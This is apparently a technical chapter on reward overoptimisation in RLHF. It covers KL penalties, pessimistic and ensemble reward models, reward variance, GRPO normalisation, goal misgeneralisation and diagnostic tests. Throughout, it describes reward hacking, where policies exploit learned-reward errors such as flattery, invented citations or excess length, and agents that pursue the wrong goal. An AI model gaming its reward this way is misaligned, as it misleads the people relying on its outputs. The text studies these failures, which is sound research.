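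KL divergence alone isn't enough to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the policy at β = 2 gives the bad answer eight times as often as best-of-10 sampling, though its divergence is only 0.29. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.4, from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which holds if no two answers tie. The policy shifts probability only towards the bad answer, while best-of-10 mostly shifts it towards ordinary answers that score very slightly higher.

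*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a 2022 test in which Bai and colleagues used a preference dataset instead of a gold model. They split the comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half, then trained a policy on one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer raised the score on the second. This kind of test probably detects the problem late, because two models fitted to similar comparisons share some of their errors.

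### Why the curve turns down

Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. Suppose a learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of learned reward then brings, on average, a true gain of

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of learned reward adds half a point of true reward on average. The learned reward overstates the improvement, but raising it never lowers the average true reward.

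A fall requires a different kind of error. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to how the reward model behaves on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, a learned preference for length can fail once answers are longer than any in that data. They link this kind of error to *b* and independent noise to *a*.

If unfamiliar answers are the main problem, new comparisons should help most when they use answers from the current policy. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of splitting a training run into k rounds and fitting a new reward model before each one. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the final true reward is b · d · log k higher than with a single round. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one round that covers a distance of 4 ends at a true reward of 1.2, while four rounds that each cover a distance of 1 gain 1 per round and end at 4.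 They didn't test these assumptions, and the formula must fail for very short rounds, since otherwise the gain would grow without limit as k increases.

### What later measurements changed

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits the decline that Rafailov and colleagues found with DPO and similar methods. The formula had about half the error of a quadratic curve when win rates judged by GPT-4 were used in place of gold scores. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

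Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality. The best of N draws is better than the average by about √(2 log N) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2M. Limiting the divergence to K separately caps the improvement at √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower cap applies. Raising K much above log M therefore can't improve the policy and only risks overoptimisation.

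This greatly limits how much extra data helps. To justify twice the divergence, engineers would need to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues trained proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each one, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. A curve in √log M, with a constant added, explained 95–99% of the variation in these peaks, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so it is less certain that the growth follows a square root than that it is slow.

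They didn't train a policy with reinforcement learning or use human labels. They reweighted sampled answers with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which gave the same pattern as best-of-n sampling. The law also describes only the height of the peak, not how steeply the true reward falls afterwards.

### When a KL penalty does not help

Going from β = 2 to β = 1 in the example raised the bad answer's share from 8% to 89%. In general, if an answer has starting probability p and its learned reward is A points above that of all the others, it takes more than half of the probability once β falls below

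A / log[(1 − p)/p]

For the bad answer, A = 9 and p = 0.001, so the limit is 9 / 6.9 = 1.3. A penalty does little to prevent a bad answer that the starting model already gives often, such as flattery, because the logarithm is then small.

It also fails if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows. Kwa and colleagues studied this case in 2024. The table compares normal errors, with a standard deviation of 1, to heavy-tailed errors for which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t². It gives the size of error found in one answer in a thousand, a million and a trillion, and the β needed to keep such an answer below half of the probability when all other answers score 0:

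| Starting probability | Normal error | β needed | Heavy-tailed error | β needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.1 | 0.45 | 32 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 0.34 | 1,000 | 72 |
| One in a trillion | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 36,000 |

If the errors are normally distributed, rarer answers need a weaker penalty, so one penalty strength β is enough for all of them. If true quality is also normally distributed and independent of the error, the best policy gains Var(true reward)/β in true reward, so weakening the penalty increases the gain. No value of β is enough when the errors are heavy-tailed, because there is always a rarer answer that needs a stronger penalty.

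A policy can then get a large learned reward while hardly changing. If it gives the one-in-a-trillion answer with probability 1 in 10,000, its learned return rises by 100, but its KL divergence is only about 0.002. It answers as before 99.99% of the time, so its true return is almost the same. The penalty prevents a disaster here, but the objective no longer rewards real improvement.

This calculation describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Reinforcement learning only reinforces answers that it samples, and it won't sample a one-in-a-trillion answer unless earlier training steps have made it more likely. Real reward models also have a maximum score, so the practical question is how large their errors get among the answers that training can reach.

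When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, like ending training early. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Lambert, however, claims in a textbook chapter that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their training settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

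Even when the penalty works, it holds back rare excellent answers as much as rare bad ones, because it depends only on how probabilities change. If the answer in the example had really been worth 10, the policy at β = 2 would still have given it only 8% of the time. To keep out the bad answer without losing the good one, the training program needs some information about which scores are reliable.

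### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

One way to do this is to score each policy by the lowest value still plausible given the data. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that this kind of pessimism can succeed where ordinary maximum likelihood fails.

Their example has four answers and two features that matter. To make it concrete, suppose the features are an invented citation, worth −1, and a friendly greeting, worth 0.1. The data contain thousands of comparisons between the answer with both features and the answer with only the citation, and one comparison between the answer with only the citation and the answer with neither feature.

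By the Bradley–Terry formula, the single comparison favours the invented citation 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward gives a higher score to answers with citations of this kind, and the policy picks one whose true reward is at least 1 below that of the best answer. More comparisons of the first kind cannot correct this, because both answers in them contain the citation. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss in true reward stays above 0.1 however large the dataset is.

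For a numerical illustration, suppose the fitted values are 1 for the citation, uncertain by 3, and 0.1 for the greeting, uncertain by 0.05. The pessimistic score subtracts the uncertainty of every feature that an answer has:

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation and greeting | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.95 |
| Citation only | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
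| Greeting only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The first answer scores highest under the ordinary reward, and the last answer, which is the best, scores highest under the pessimistic one. The last answer can still score highest without having appeared in any comparison, because the value of its only feature could be learned from the comparisons.

The general proof uses the same three-part limit on regret as before, with pessimistic values in place of Ĵ. The optimiser's shortfall is zero if it finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value. With high probability, pessimistic values are no higher than the true ones, so the overvaluation of that policy isn't positive. Only the undervaluation of the best policy remains, and it is small under the coverage assumption, which is that the data determine well how good the best policy is compared with some reference. An ordinary reward model would also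 need good coverage of whatever policy the optimiser finds.

Under this assumption, the loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) for n comparisons and d features. The proof requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. For more general reward models, Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the estimation error includes a term that more data doesn't remove. They also say the pessimistic calculation may not be usable directly with neural networks, and they regard penalties that keep a policy near its starting point as a practical substitute.

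Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward model itself, so that training needs no KL penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps:

1. The program draws several answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. It adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference answer, while still fitting the human comparisons.

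An overrated answer loses its high score if the comparisons contain little evidence about it, because lowering the score barely worsens the reward model's fit to them. A good answer keeps its score if the comparisons support it. Methods that train a reward against an opposing policy are often unstable, but this one doesn't have to train an opponent. Selecting answers with the reward model itself is the best way to get high scores under that model, so step 1 already finds the strongest opponent of this type.

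Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts. When the PET reward model picked the best of several summaries, its choice beat a human-written one 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for an ordinary reward model. They also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward using PPO with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting behaviour but still performed about as well as, or better than, DPO and other recent methods. In a second test, on film reviews with a known true reward, PET beat the methods they compared it with.

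These results are evidence against the idea that a large KL divergence always means overoptimisation. But the selected summaries still lost to human-written ones more often than not, so PET can't have removed every error that matters. Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model, while Xu and colleagues claim that a policy can search greedily for a high pessimistic reward without overoptimising. Their theory guarantees only that PET does about as well as selecting answers with any other reward model, provided the data cover the answers that the other model would select.

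### Where pessimism fails

Too much pessimism can leave a system with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, August 2026) gives an example. Every prompt has the same two possible answers, and an answer's reward is 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is not. The first answer is guaranteed to be acceptable, except perhaps on one unknown prompt, where the second is guaranteed to be acceptable instead. On each prompt, the answer without this guarantee may or may not be acceptable.

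Suppose a new prompt was not in the training data. It could be the exception, so some rewards that fit the data accept only the first answer and others accept only the second. A pessimistic method that gives each answer the lowest score from any of these rewards scores both at 0, even though always choosing the first answer would be wrong on at most one prompt.

Hanneke and colleagues solve this by learning comparisons instead of scores. Their program learns to judge which of two answers is better, compares every pair of candidates, and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose B candidates are unacceptable and the program correctly judges every pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable candidate. Each acceptable candidate then wins at least B times. An unacceptable candidate can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it wins at most B − 1 times, and the answer the program returns must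 be acceptable.

The construction doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who take the worst case of a policy's average reward over all prompts. If no single prompt is very common, always choosing the first answer has a worst-case average close to 1, so their version of pessimism would choose correctly here. The failure comes from assuming the worst separately for every answer, as if every prompt could be the exception at once. Hanneke and colleagues also give an example in which pessimism succeeds. In it, answers have a fixed order, and those up to an unknown position are acceptable. If at least one candidate is acceptable, the earliest candidate must be acceptable too. Both examples are mathematical, with rewards of 0 or 1, so they don't show how often either situation occurs with language models.

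### What ensembles can and cannot correct

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answers. Their disagreement gives a simple estimate of uncertainty, because when they disagree about an answer, at least one of them is wrong. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of individual errors, while taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism.

Suppose an engineer fits five reward models, and one of them overrates the bad answer from the earlier example. The bad answer's scores are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2, which still beats the 1 of an ordinary answer, so an optimiser that maximises the average with no penalty would choose the bad answer. An optimiser that maximises the lowest score would choose the ordinary answer, because the bad answer's lowest score is 0.

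How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each model independently overrates one answer in a thousand, all five overrate only one answer in 10¹⁵. By the formula for the KL penalty, the lowest safe β then drops from 1.3 to 0.26, so the policy can move much further from the starting model. If all five overrate the same answers, the limit stays at 1.3 and the extra models don't help. Even if only one in a hundred of their errors is shared, the limit is 0.78, because optimisation favours the answers that all five overrate.

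Reward models in an ensemble tend to share errors when they are fitted to the same comparisons, including any consistent mistakes in the labels. They then agree where they are wrong, so the ensemble gives no warning. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that ensembles can reduce the harm from overoptimisation. The title of one, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), includes the limit: *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

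Using the lowest score can also penalise good answers. If four models correctly give an unusual but excellent answer 10 and the fifth gives it 0, the ensemble's score is 0. Adding models makes it less likely that all of them overrate a bad answer, but more likely that at least one underrates a good answer.

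## When the reward is sound and the optimiser fails

Even when a reward ranks behaviour correctly, the optimiser can fail to find a policy that scores well on it. This probably happened with Tien and colleagues' HalfCheetah robot, because a better policy scored far higher on the learned reward than the one training produced. The usual causes are too little exploration, scores that barely differ, unstable training, too strong a KL penalty and a reward that changes while the policy learns.

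### How a score changes a policy

A language model computes a number called a *logit* for each option and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. In the simplest case every answer y has its own logit θ(y), and π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ exp(θ(z)), where the sum runs over all answers z. *Policy-gradient* methods such as PPO estimate how the learned return Ĵ would change if each logit rose slightly, then adjust the policy in the direction that raises Ĵ. Raising θ(y) adds probability to y in proportion to π(y), and rescaling takes the same amount from all answers according to their shares. The first effect gains π(y) · r̂(y) and the second loses π(y) · Ĵ, so

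∂Ĵ/∂θ(y) = π(y) · [r̂(y) − Ĵ]

An answer therefore gets a strong push only if the policy already gives it fairly often and its score is well above the average. Suppose two reward models score the same three equally likely answers:

| Answer | First model's score | Push | Second model's score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1.00 | −0.0033 | 0 | −1.67 |
| Middle | 1.01 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Best | 1.02 | +0.0033 | 10 | +1.67 |

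Both models rank the answers perfectly, but the second pushes the policy towards the best answer 500 times as hard.

The formula also shows that some reward errors do little harm. If the second model wrongly gave the worst answer 3 points, the average would be 6 and that answer would still lose probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) concludes that a wrong score below the starting policy's average is usually harmless, unless it belongs to one of the best answers.

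### Reward variance

The key quantity in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is *reward variance*, the variance of the learned reward over a policy's answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random answers. In the example, the variances are 0.000067 and 16.7, a ratio of 250,000, or 500².

Razin and colleagues prove three results. The first is a lower limit on the time that training needs to raise the return by a given amount. For language models this limit is proportional to

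1 / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance raises the limit tenfold. For a policy with a separate logit for every answer, the limit is proportional to one over the standard deviation, which gives the same factor of 500 as the example. Both limits apply to the true return as well as the learned one. A small gradient alone wouldn't prove these limits, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof rules out such growth by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small.

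The second result is that a more accurate reward model can raise the true return more slowly. One reward model might order all answers correctly but give them nearly equal scores. Another might give a high score to one good answer and order nearly all the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, the second model could have an accuracy of 0.2% and still raise the true return much faster. How fast depends on how often the starting policy already gives the good answer. The theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models generally raise the true return slowly.

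Thirdly, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose A and B are equally good answers, and one reward model scores only A highly while another scores only B highly. A policy that often gives A and almost never B will learn quickly from the first model and very slowly from the second. The second model is better for a policy that often gives B and almost never A.

The last two proofs assume a separate logit for every answer, and all three assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

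When a reward model ranks answers as people do but scores them too close together, the resulting failure counts as an optimisation failure because the ranking is correct. Best-of-n sampling would still work, since it uses only the order. But an engineer may still have to fix the problem by changing the reward model. Razin and colleagues suggest training it to leave larger gaps between answers, although they consider the best way to raise the variance of its scores an open question.

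### How large the effect is in language models

Razin and colleagues tested their theory on Pythia, an open language model, in a version with 2.8 billion parameters. A published reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. They fitted five reward models, which differed in how many of the compared answers came from the starting model. A sixth reward used ArmoRM's own scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They then put all the rewards on the same overall scale:

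| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the starting model | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, half of the prompts with such pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Learned, no such pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% |

They trained policies on these rewards with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt. The compressed reward raised the true return much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward worked better than the true reward, but this advantage disappeared with longer training, as the true return levelled off sooner under learned rewards and could start to fall.

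After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. In four repeats with a Pythia model of 1 billion parameters, the correlation with the training reward was between 0.66 and 0.94, but the correlation with true reward was only between 0.26 and 0.41. Variance is thus a better predictor of how fast a policy will raise its learned reward than of whether people will like the result. Averaging variance with accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than either did alone. Each correlation is based on only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to optimise. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) cites this work as showing that variance matters more than accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

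A second experiment used four publicly available reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward for three starting models, averaged over three runs:

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, trained on example answers | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
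| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model produced the largest true gain for each starting model, although the lead for Pythia was within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate reward model and had the highest variance for all three starting models. Training on it raised its own score the most but never produced the largest true gain.

### Whether normalisation solves the problem

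In the three-answer example, multiplying the first model's scores by 500 would make the two columns of pushes identical. But Razin and colleagues found that scaling up rewards didn't change their results. They point out that training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so a larger scale also amplifies the noise in the estimate.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, rescales the rewards for each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 0, 5 and 10, even though the gaps between them are 500 times larger.

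This division would also cancel most of the factor of 0.001 in the compressed reward, so Razin and colleagues' result with that reward probably doesn't carry over to GRPO. They used GRPO only to repeat the comparison of public reward models. The best reward model again varied with the starting model, but for one of the three starting models the gains all lay between 0.274 and 0.290, too close to separate. They also drew only two answers per prompt, in which case GRPO gives the higher-scoring one the same advantage however small the gap in reward. Any remaining differences between reward models therefore can't come from the size of the gaps.

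Normalisation works well when small differences in score are reliable. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, studied it on mathematics problems where a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. They prove that the objective bends less sharply on prompts with low reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps there. Normalisation improved results for models with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

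Learned rewards are noisier. Suppose errors raise the worst answer's score by 0.02 and lower the best answer's by 0.01. Scores of 0, 5 and 10 become 0.02, 5 and 9.99, and the advantages barely change. But scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 become 1.02, 1.01 and 1.01, so GRPO gives the worst answer the highest advantage, 1.41. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's update for a prompt has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance.

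In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), dropping the division improved the quality and variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model, but had little effect when the reward was sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also reports faster progress and a higher peak without the division, but only in a single diagnostic run.

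According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), common reward models for image generators give almost the same score to different images made from one prompt. Normalisation divides by the standard deviation of these scores, which is so small that trivial differences are magnified. Training on them keeps raising the policy's score while the images get worse. Normalisation then removes an optimisation failure but exposes a reward-learning failure that slow training had hidden.

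Some newer algorithms therefore leave out the division. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes one of them, Dr. GRPO, which only subtracts the group's average. That method brings back the 500-fold difference in the example.

### Rare successes and too little exploration

Even with perfect scores, normalisation only partly makes up for a good answer being rare. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the push towards correct answers is p(1 − p). The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it leaves a push of √(p(1 − p)):

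| Chance of a correct answer | Push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

When the model succeeds one time in a million, the update towards success is 250,000 times weaker than when it succeeds half the time. If the update is divided by the reward's standard deviation, as in GRPO, it is 500 times weaker. *MMR1* (2025) similarly argues that, under GRPO, prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee a larger expected improvement.

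These figures are averages over unlimited samples, but a real training run draws only a few answers per prompt. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being correct and the program draws eight, all eight are wrong 99.2% of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the formula for the advantage divides zero by zero. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, standard programs set the advantages to zero in this case, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

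This is a failure of *exploration*, the process of trying behaviour that the policy doesn't already favour. The corridor robot that never reached its charger had the same problem. A reward given only for complete success makes exploration harder because a near miss scores no higher than a complete failure. Exploration can also decline during training. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that the variance of an image generator's rewards kept shrinking as its outputs became less diverse.

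One remedy is to choose more informative groups of answers. *COPO* (2025) describes DAPO, a method that drops prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. PODS, listed in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), draws more answers than it needs and trains on the subset whose rewards vary most. Both avoid wasted updates, but neither helps when the policy never succeeds on a prompt.

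Making the task easier can help when the optimiser stalls. *TLA-Prover* (2026) trained a model to write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing software. When GRPO stalled, the researchers gave the model broken specifications to repair, so that some attempts scored higher than others.

Creating variance in rewards artificially doesn't add information. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding k made-up answers with a reward of 0 to a group of correct answers. With eight correct answers, each gets an advantage of 0.33 for k = 1 and about 3 for k = 72, and the advantage keeps growing with k. The added zeros don't show which of the eight answers is best, and the researchers warn that a larger advantage doesn't mean better performance.

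### Penalties, instability and changing rewards

A KL penalty can keep a policy from scoring well even when the reward is right. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and that answer's reward is 1 point above that of the alternatives. The best policy under the penalty gives the good answer more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 2.7% of the time at β = 1. An optimiser that reaches 2.7% has solved the penalised problem, but the policy still scores far below the maximum on the learned reward. The choice of β caused this shortfall, so longer training won't remove it. Longer training also won't help if the policy is too simple to express the best behaviour, as in one of the cases that Shi and colleagues analysed.

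Instability is a different problem, in which training changes the policy a lot but in poor directions. Long answers make it more likely. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the final reward from unfinished text, and updates the policy according to how far the actual reward differs from the prediction. Early in training these predictions are poor, so each token gets credit or blame for a score that may depend on hundreds of later tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that this noise in assigning credit makes PPO more sensitive to its limits on policy changes and harder to keep stable.

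The reward can also change during training, as it does in the loop that Christiano and colleagues used. Suppose a policy has learned to give answer A 95% of the time, and new comparisons then change the reward so that B scores 1 point higher than A. The push towards B is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048, compared with 0.25 if the policy still gave each answer half of the time. The policy trained on the old reward therefore learns the new one about a fifth as fast at first, and its final behaviour may suit an earlier version of the reward better than the last one. This calculation doesn't show how often the delay matters in practice.

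### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy scores well on a correct reward during training, then skilfully pursues something else in a new situation. The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

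In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents to play the game CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to random places. The agents often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level, though they missed it less often than an agent that ignored it would have. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, and mostly picked up coins in passing.

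The policy-gradient formula explains why training didn't correct them. On every training level, "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both earn 1. If the policy follows only these two strategies, the average reward is also 1, so the gradient favours neither. If the coin were placed randomly in 10% of levels, and an agent heading for the end picked it up in passing 55% of the time, heading for the end would earn 0.955 on average. Going to the coin would still earn 1, so the gradient would favour it.

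In the 2021 experiments, the agent misgeneralised less the more often the coin was in a random place during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct in every level and the optimiser gets nearly all the reward available in training, so this is neither a reward-learning failure nor an ordinary optimisation failure. All the regret on the new levels would still count against the optimiser, because the reward is right and a better policy exists. But the usual remedies for a weak optimiser, such as longer training on the same levels, wouldn't help.

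The cause resembles the case of the large red box, where the data didn't show whether size or colour mattered. There the gap in the data caused an error in the reward model, whereas in CoinRun it causes one in the policy. If an agent trained on a learned reward runs past the coin, the learned reward's score for that run helps to identify the error. A high score means the reward is wrong, while a low one suggests the policy has learned the wrong goal.

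### Signs in the training records

The most direct sign of a stalled optimiser is a group of answers that all get the same reward. In one *TLA-Prover* run, every answer hit the 768-token limit before it was finished, so all got the minimum score and training stopped improving the model. *TLA-Prover* recommends logging the standard deviation of rewards at every step, because the loss curve may not reveal the problem. *SCOPE-RL* defines a similar measure, the share of prompts on which rewards vary at all.

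Equal rewards can also mean that every answer is correct. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average score distinguishes this from every answer being wrong. With a learned reward, nobody knows the maximum score, so eight nearly equal scores may come from eight equally good answers, a policy that keeps giving nearly the same answer, or a reward model that misses real differences between answers.

The KL divergence from the starting model is similarly ambiguous. If it stays near zero, the KL penalty may be too strong or the reward too flat, but the starting model may also have been good already. If it grows quickly, training may be unstable or the policy may be exploiting the reward. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which the reward rose and then collapsed, while the divergence grew and the answers became very short. Setting a minimum length made training more stable.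 A collapse in the learned reward suggests that the optimiser failed, since overoptimisation normally raises that reward, but the reward may be flawed as well.

Results that vary across random seeds are another warning sign of optimiser failure. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) splits the variation in performance into parts due to the choice of reward function and to training. If two runs on one reward score 8 and 2, and two on another score 6 and 4, both rewards average 5 and all the variation comes from training. In the paper's experiments, where language models wrote the reward functions, training accounted for more of the variation in continuous control tasks. A small test set can produce a similar spread by chance. An early *TLA-Prover* test with six problems had a standard error of about 20 percentage points, too large to tell a better model from a lucky seed.

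Agreement between seeds does not prove that the optimiser succeeded, because all the runs can fall short of the best available result by a similar amount. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5% on a set of mathematics tests, while three runs with a variant of PPO averaged 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9%. The gap is small, but every PPO run scored higher than every GRPO run.

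## Tests that compare and retrain policies

Nobody knows the highest return that a learned reward allows, so testers need a second policy to compare with the trained one. If the second policy scores higher on the same reward, the optimiser could have done better. If it scores lower but people like it more, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

### Comparing two policies

This test needs the frozen learned reward, the trained policy π̂ and a comparison policy π′ that people consider good. In artificial experiments, π′ is usually a policy trained on the true reward. Elsewhere it can be an earlier version of the system, a different system or a set of human-written answers. The tester scores both policies with the learned reward, then ranks them by the true reward or by people's judgments.

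Suppose π′ has the higher learned return. The best policy under the learned reward, π̂\*, scores at least as high as π′, so

Ĵ(π̂\*) − Ĵ(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π̂) > 0

The optimiser has therefore fallen short by at least the measured gap. In the other case, the trained policy scores higher although people prefer π′:

Ĵ(π̂) > Ĵ(π′) and J(π̂) < J(π′)

A reward that ranked policies as people do couldn't satisfy both inequalities, so this reward misranks the pair. Neither proof depends on how the two policies were produced.

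In the three-outcome example, an observer couldn't tell which of the two half-trained policies had the bad reward, because both had a learned return of 6.67. A comparison policy that always picks A settles this. The sound reward gives it 9, so the optimiser has failed. The unsound reward gives it 5, so the reward misranks the pair. There are four possible results:

| Higher learned return | People prefer | What follows |
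|---|---|---|
| Comparison policy | Comparison policy | The optimiser fell short. The reward is right about this pair but may be wrong elsewhere. |
| Trained policy | Comparison policy | The reward misranks the pair. The optimiser may also have fallen short. |
| Comparison policy | Trained policy | The optimiser fell short and the reward misranks the pair. |
| Trained policy | Trained policy | The test has found neither failure. |

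The first result doesn't show that the reward is sound. The example could include an outcome D, which people value at 1 and the unsound reward scores at 2. An optimiser whose policy always picks D has failed, because that policy scores 2 and one that always picks A scores 5. But a better optimiser would find C, which scores 9 and is worth nothing to people.

A misranked pair also doesn't prove that further training would do harm. In the earlier example from Gleave and colleagues, people ranked A first, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranked A first, then C, then B. If the trained policy is stuck on C and the comparison policy goes to B, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order, but more training would still lead to A.

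Tien and colleagues used this comparison to attribute failures to the reward in three of their robot tasks and to the optimiser in HalfCheetah. For language models, the starting model is a convenient comparison policy because it's always available. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to test whether training creates answers that exploit the reward or only fails to remove them. In several settings, an independent oracle rejected a larger share of answers on samples where training had raised the reward than on all samples. Training had therefore reinforced behaviour that the oracle rejects.

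### Making the comparison fair

If training used a KL penalty, the optimiser's task was to raise the penalised return, so the tester has to compare that. In an earlier example, the starting model gave a good answer 1% of the time, and its reward was 1 point above the others. If the other answers score 0 and β = 1, the figures are:

| Policy | Learned return | KL divergence | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
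| Best policy under the penalty | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Always gives the good answer | 1 | 4.6 | −3.6 |

The optimiser seems to have missed a much better policy when only learned return is counted, but its own policy scores higher once the penalty is included. To infer whether the learned reward misranks the policies, the tester should use the returns without the penalty, because people judge the answers and not how far the policy has moved.

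Human-written answers rarely reveal an optimisation failure when the objective penalises divergence from the starting model, π₀. A policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt has a divergence of −log π₀(answer). If π₀ gives each of the answer's 200 tokens a probability of 50%, the divergence is 200 × 0.693 ≈ 139, and the penalty at β = 0.1 is 13.9 points. After that deduction, even an excellent answer will usually score lower than the trained policy.

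Best-of-n sampling is a better comparison because it stays close to the starting model. By the earlier formula, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.8, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.18 points. If best-of-16 has a higher penalised return than a PPO policy, PPO has not maximised that return.

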